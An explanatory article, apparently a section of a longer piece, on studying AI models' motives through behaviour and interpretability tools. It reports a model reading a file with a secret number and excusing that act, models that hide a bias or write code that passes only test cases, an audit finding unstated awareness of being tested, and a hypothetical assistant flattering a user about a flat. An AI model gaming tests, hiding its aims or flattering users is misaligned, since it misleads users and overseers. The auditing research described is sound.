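A model can judge its own behaviour differently depending on how researchers ask about it. In one test, Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. When researchers asked about this in the same conversation, the model called its behaviour legitimate 80 percent of the time. When they gave it the full record and asked about the behaviour from the outside, it never called it legitimate. The model may have been making excuses in the first case, or having just read the file may have changed how it judged the act.

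### Looking inside the model

Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity have so far been of limited help. They raised the success rate of Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator from 40.2 percent to 46.9 percent on average on the easiest models, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models trained more strictly not to confess.

The tools helped much more with some behaviours than with others. Using chat alone, the investigator found one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 runs with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features, and in 14 with one that describes the activity in plain English. But two methods that used only the model's text found it in 15.

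Pushing models towards honesty did more harm than good, because they often confessed to faults they didn't have. In other cases the tool worked, but the investigator didn't see what its results meant. For example, some models cheat on programming tasks by writing code that works only on the test cases. The internal features in these models pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

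In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) judged explanations by whether they could predict what a model would do after a change to its prompt. AI agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity predicted the results no better than agents that only read the transcript. The test is demanding, and it suits claims about motives because different motives should produce different behaviour when circumstances change.

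A model's internal activity can still reveal things that it doesn't write. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic audited it and, using a tool that translates internal activity into English, found cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't write this. So if Ruth's assistant tells her the truth about the flat while internally representing that it is being graded, its honesty is weak evidence that it cares about her.

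### Proposals for a science of model motives

In 2026, some AI safety researchers proposed studying models' motives directly instead of cataloguing their behaviour. They want to combine behavioural evidence with internal measurements and with experiments in which rival explanations predict different results. In one of their proposals, "inverse constitution learning", researchers would work out a model's actual priorities from its behaviour, explanations and internal activity, rather than write a constitution for it, as Anthropic did for Claude.

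Researchers could look for the point at which the wish for approval outweighs concern for Ruth in her assistant's answers. They could make Ruth more and more attached to the flat, and record when the assistant stops telling her that she can't afford it. They could then use their estimate to predict what it would say about something else, such as a weak job application that she is proud of. A correct prediction would be better evidence than an explanation that only fitted the answers about the flat.

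The researchers accept that a model's priorities may be hard to put into words. They compare this to describing an author's style, where a list of habits leaves out how the habits work together. Others warn that a full description of a model's motives could quickly become too messy to use, and prefer to investigate one piece of misbehaviour at a time.

A model may also lack a single fixed set of priorities, as Kimi's conflicting verdicts on its own behaviour suggest. A list of its values would then have to include the circumstances in which each applies.
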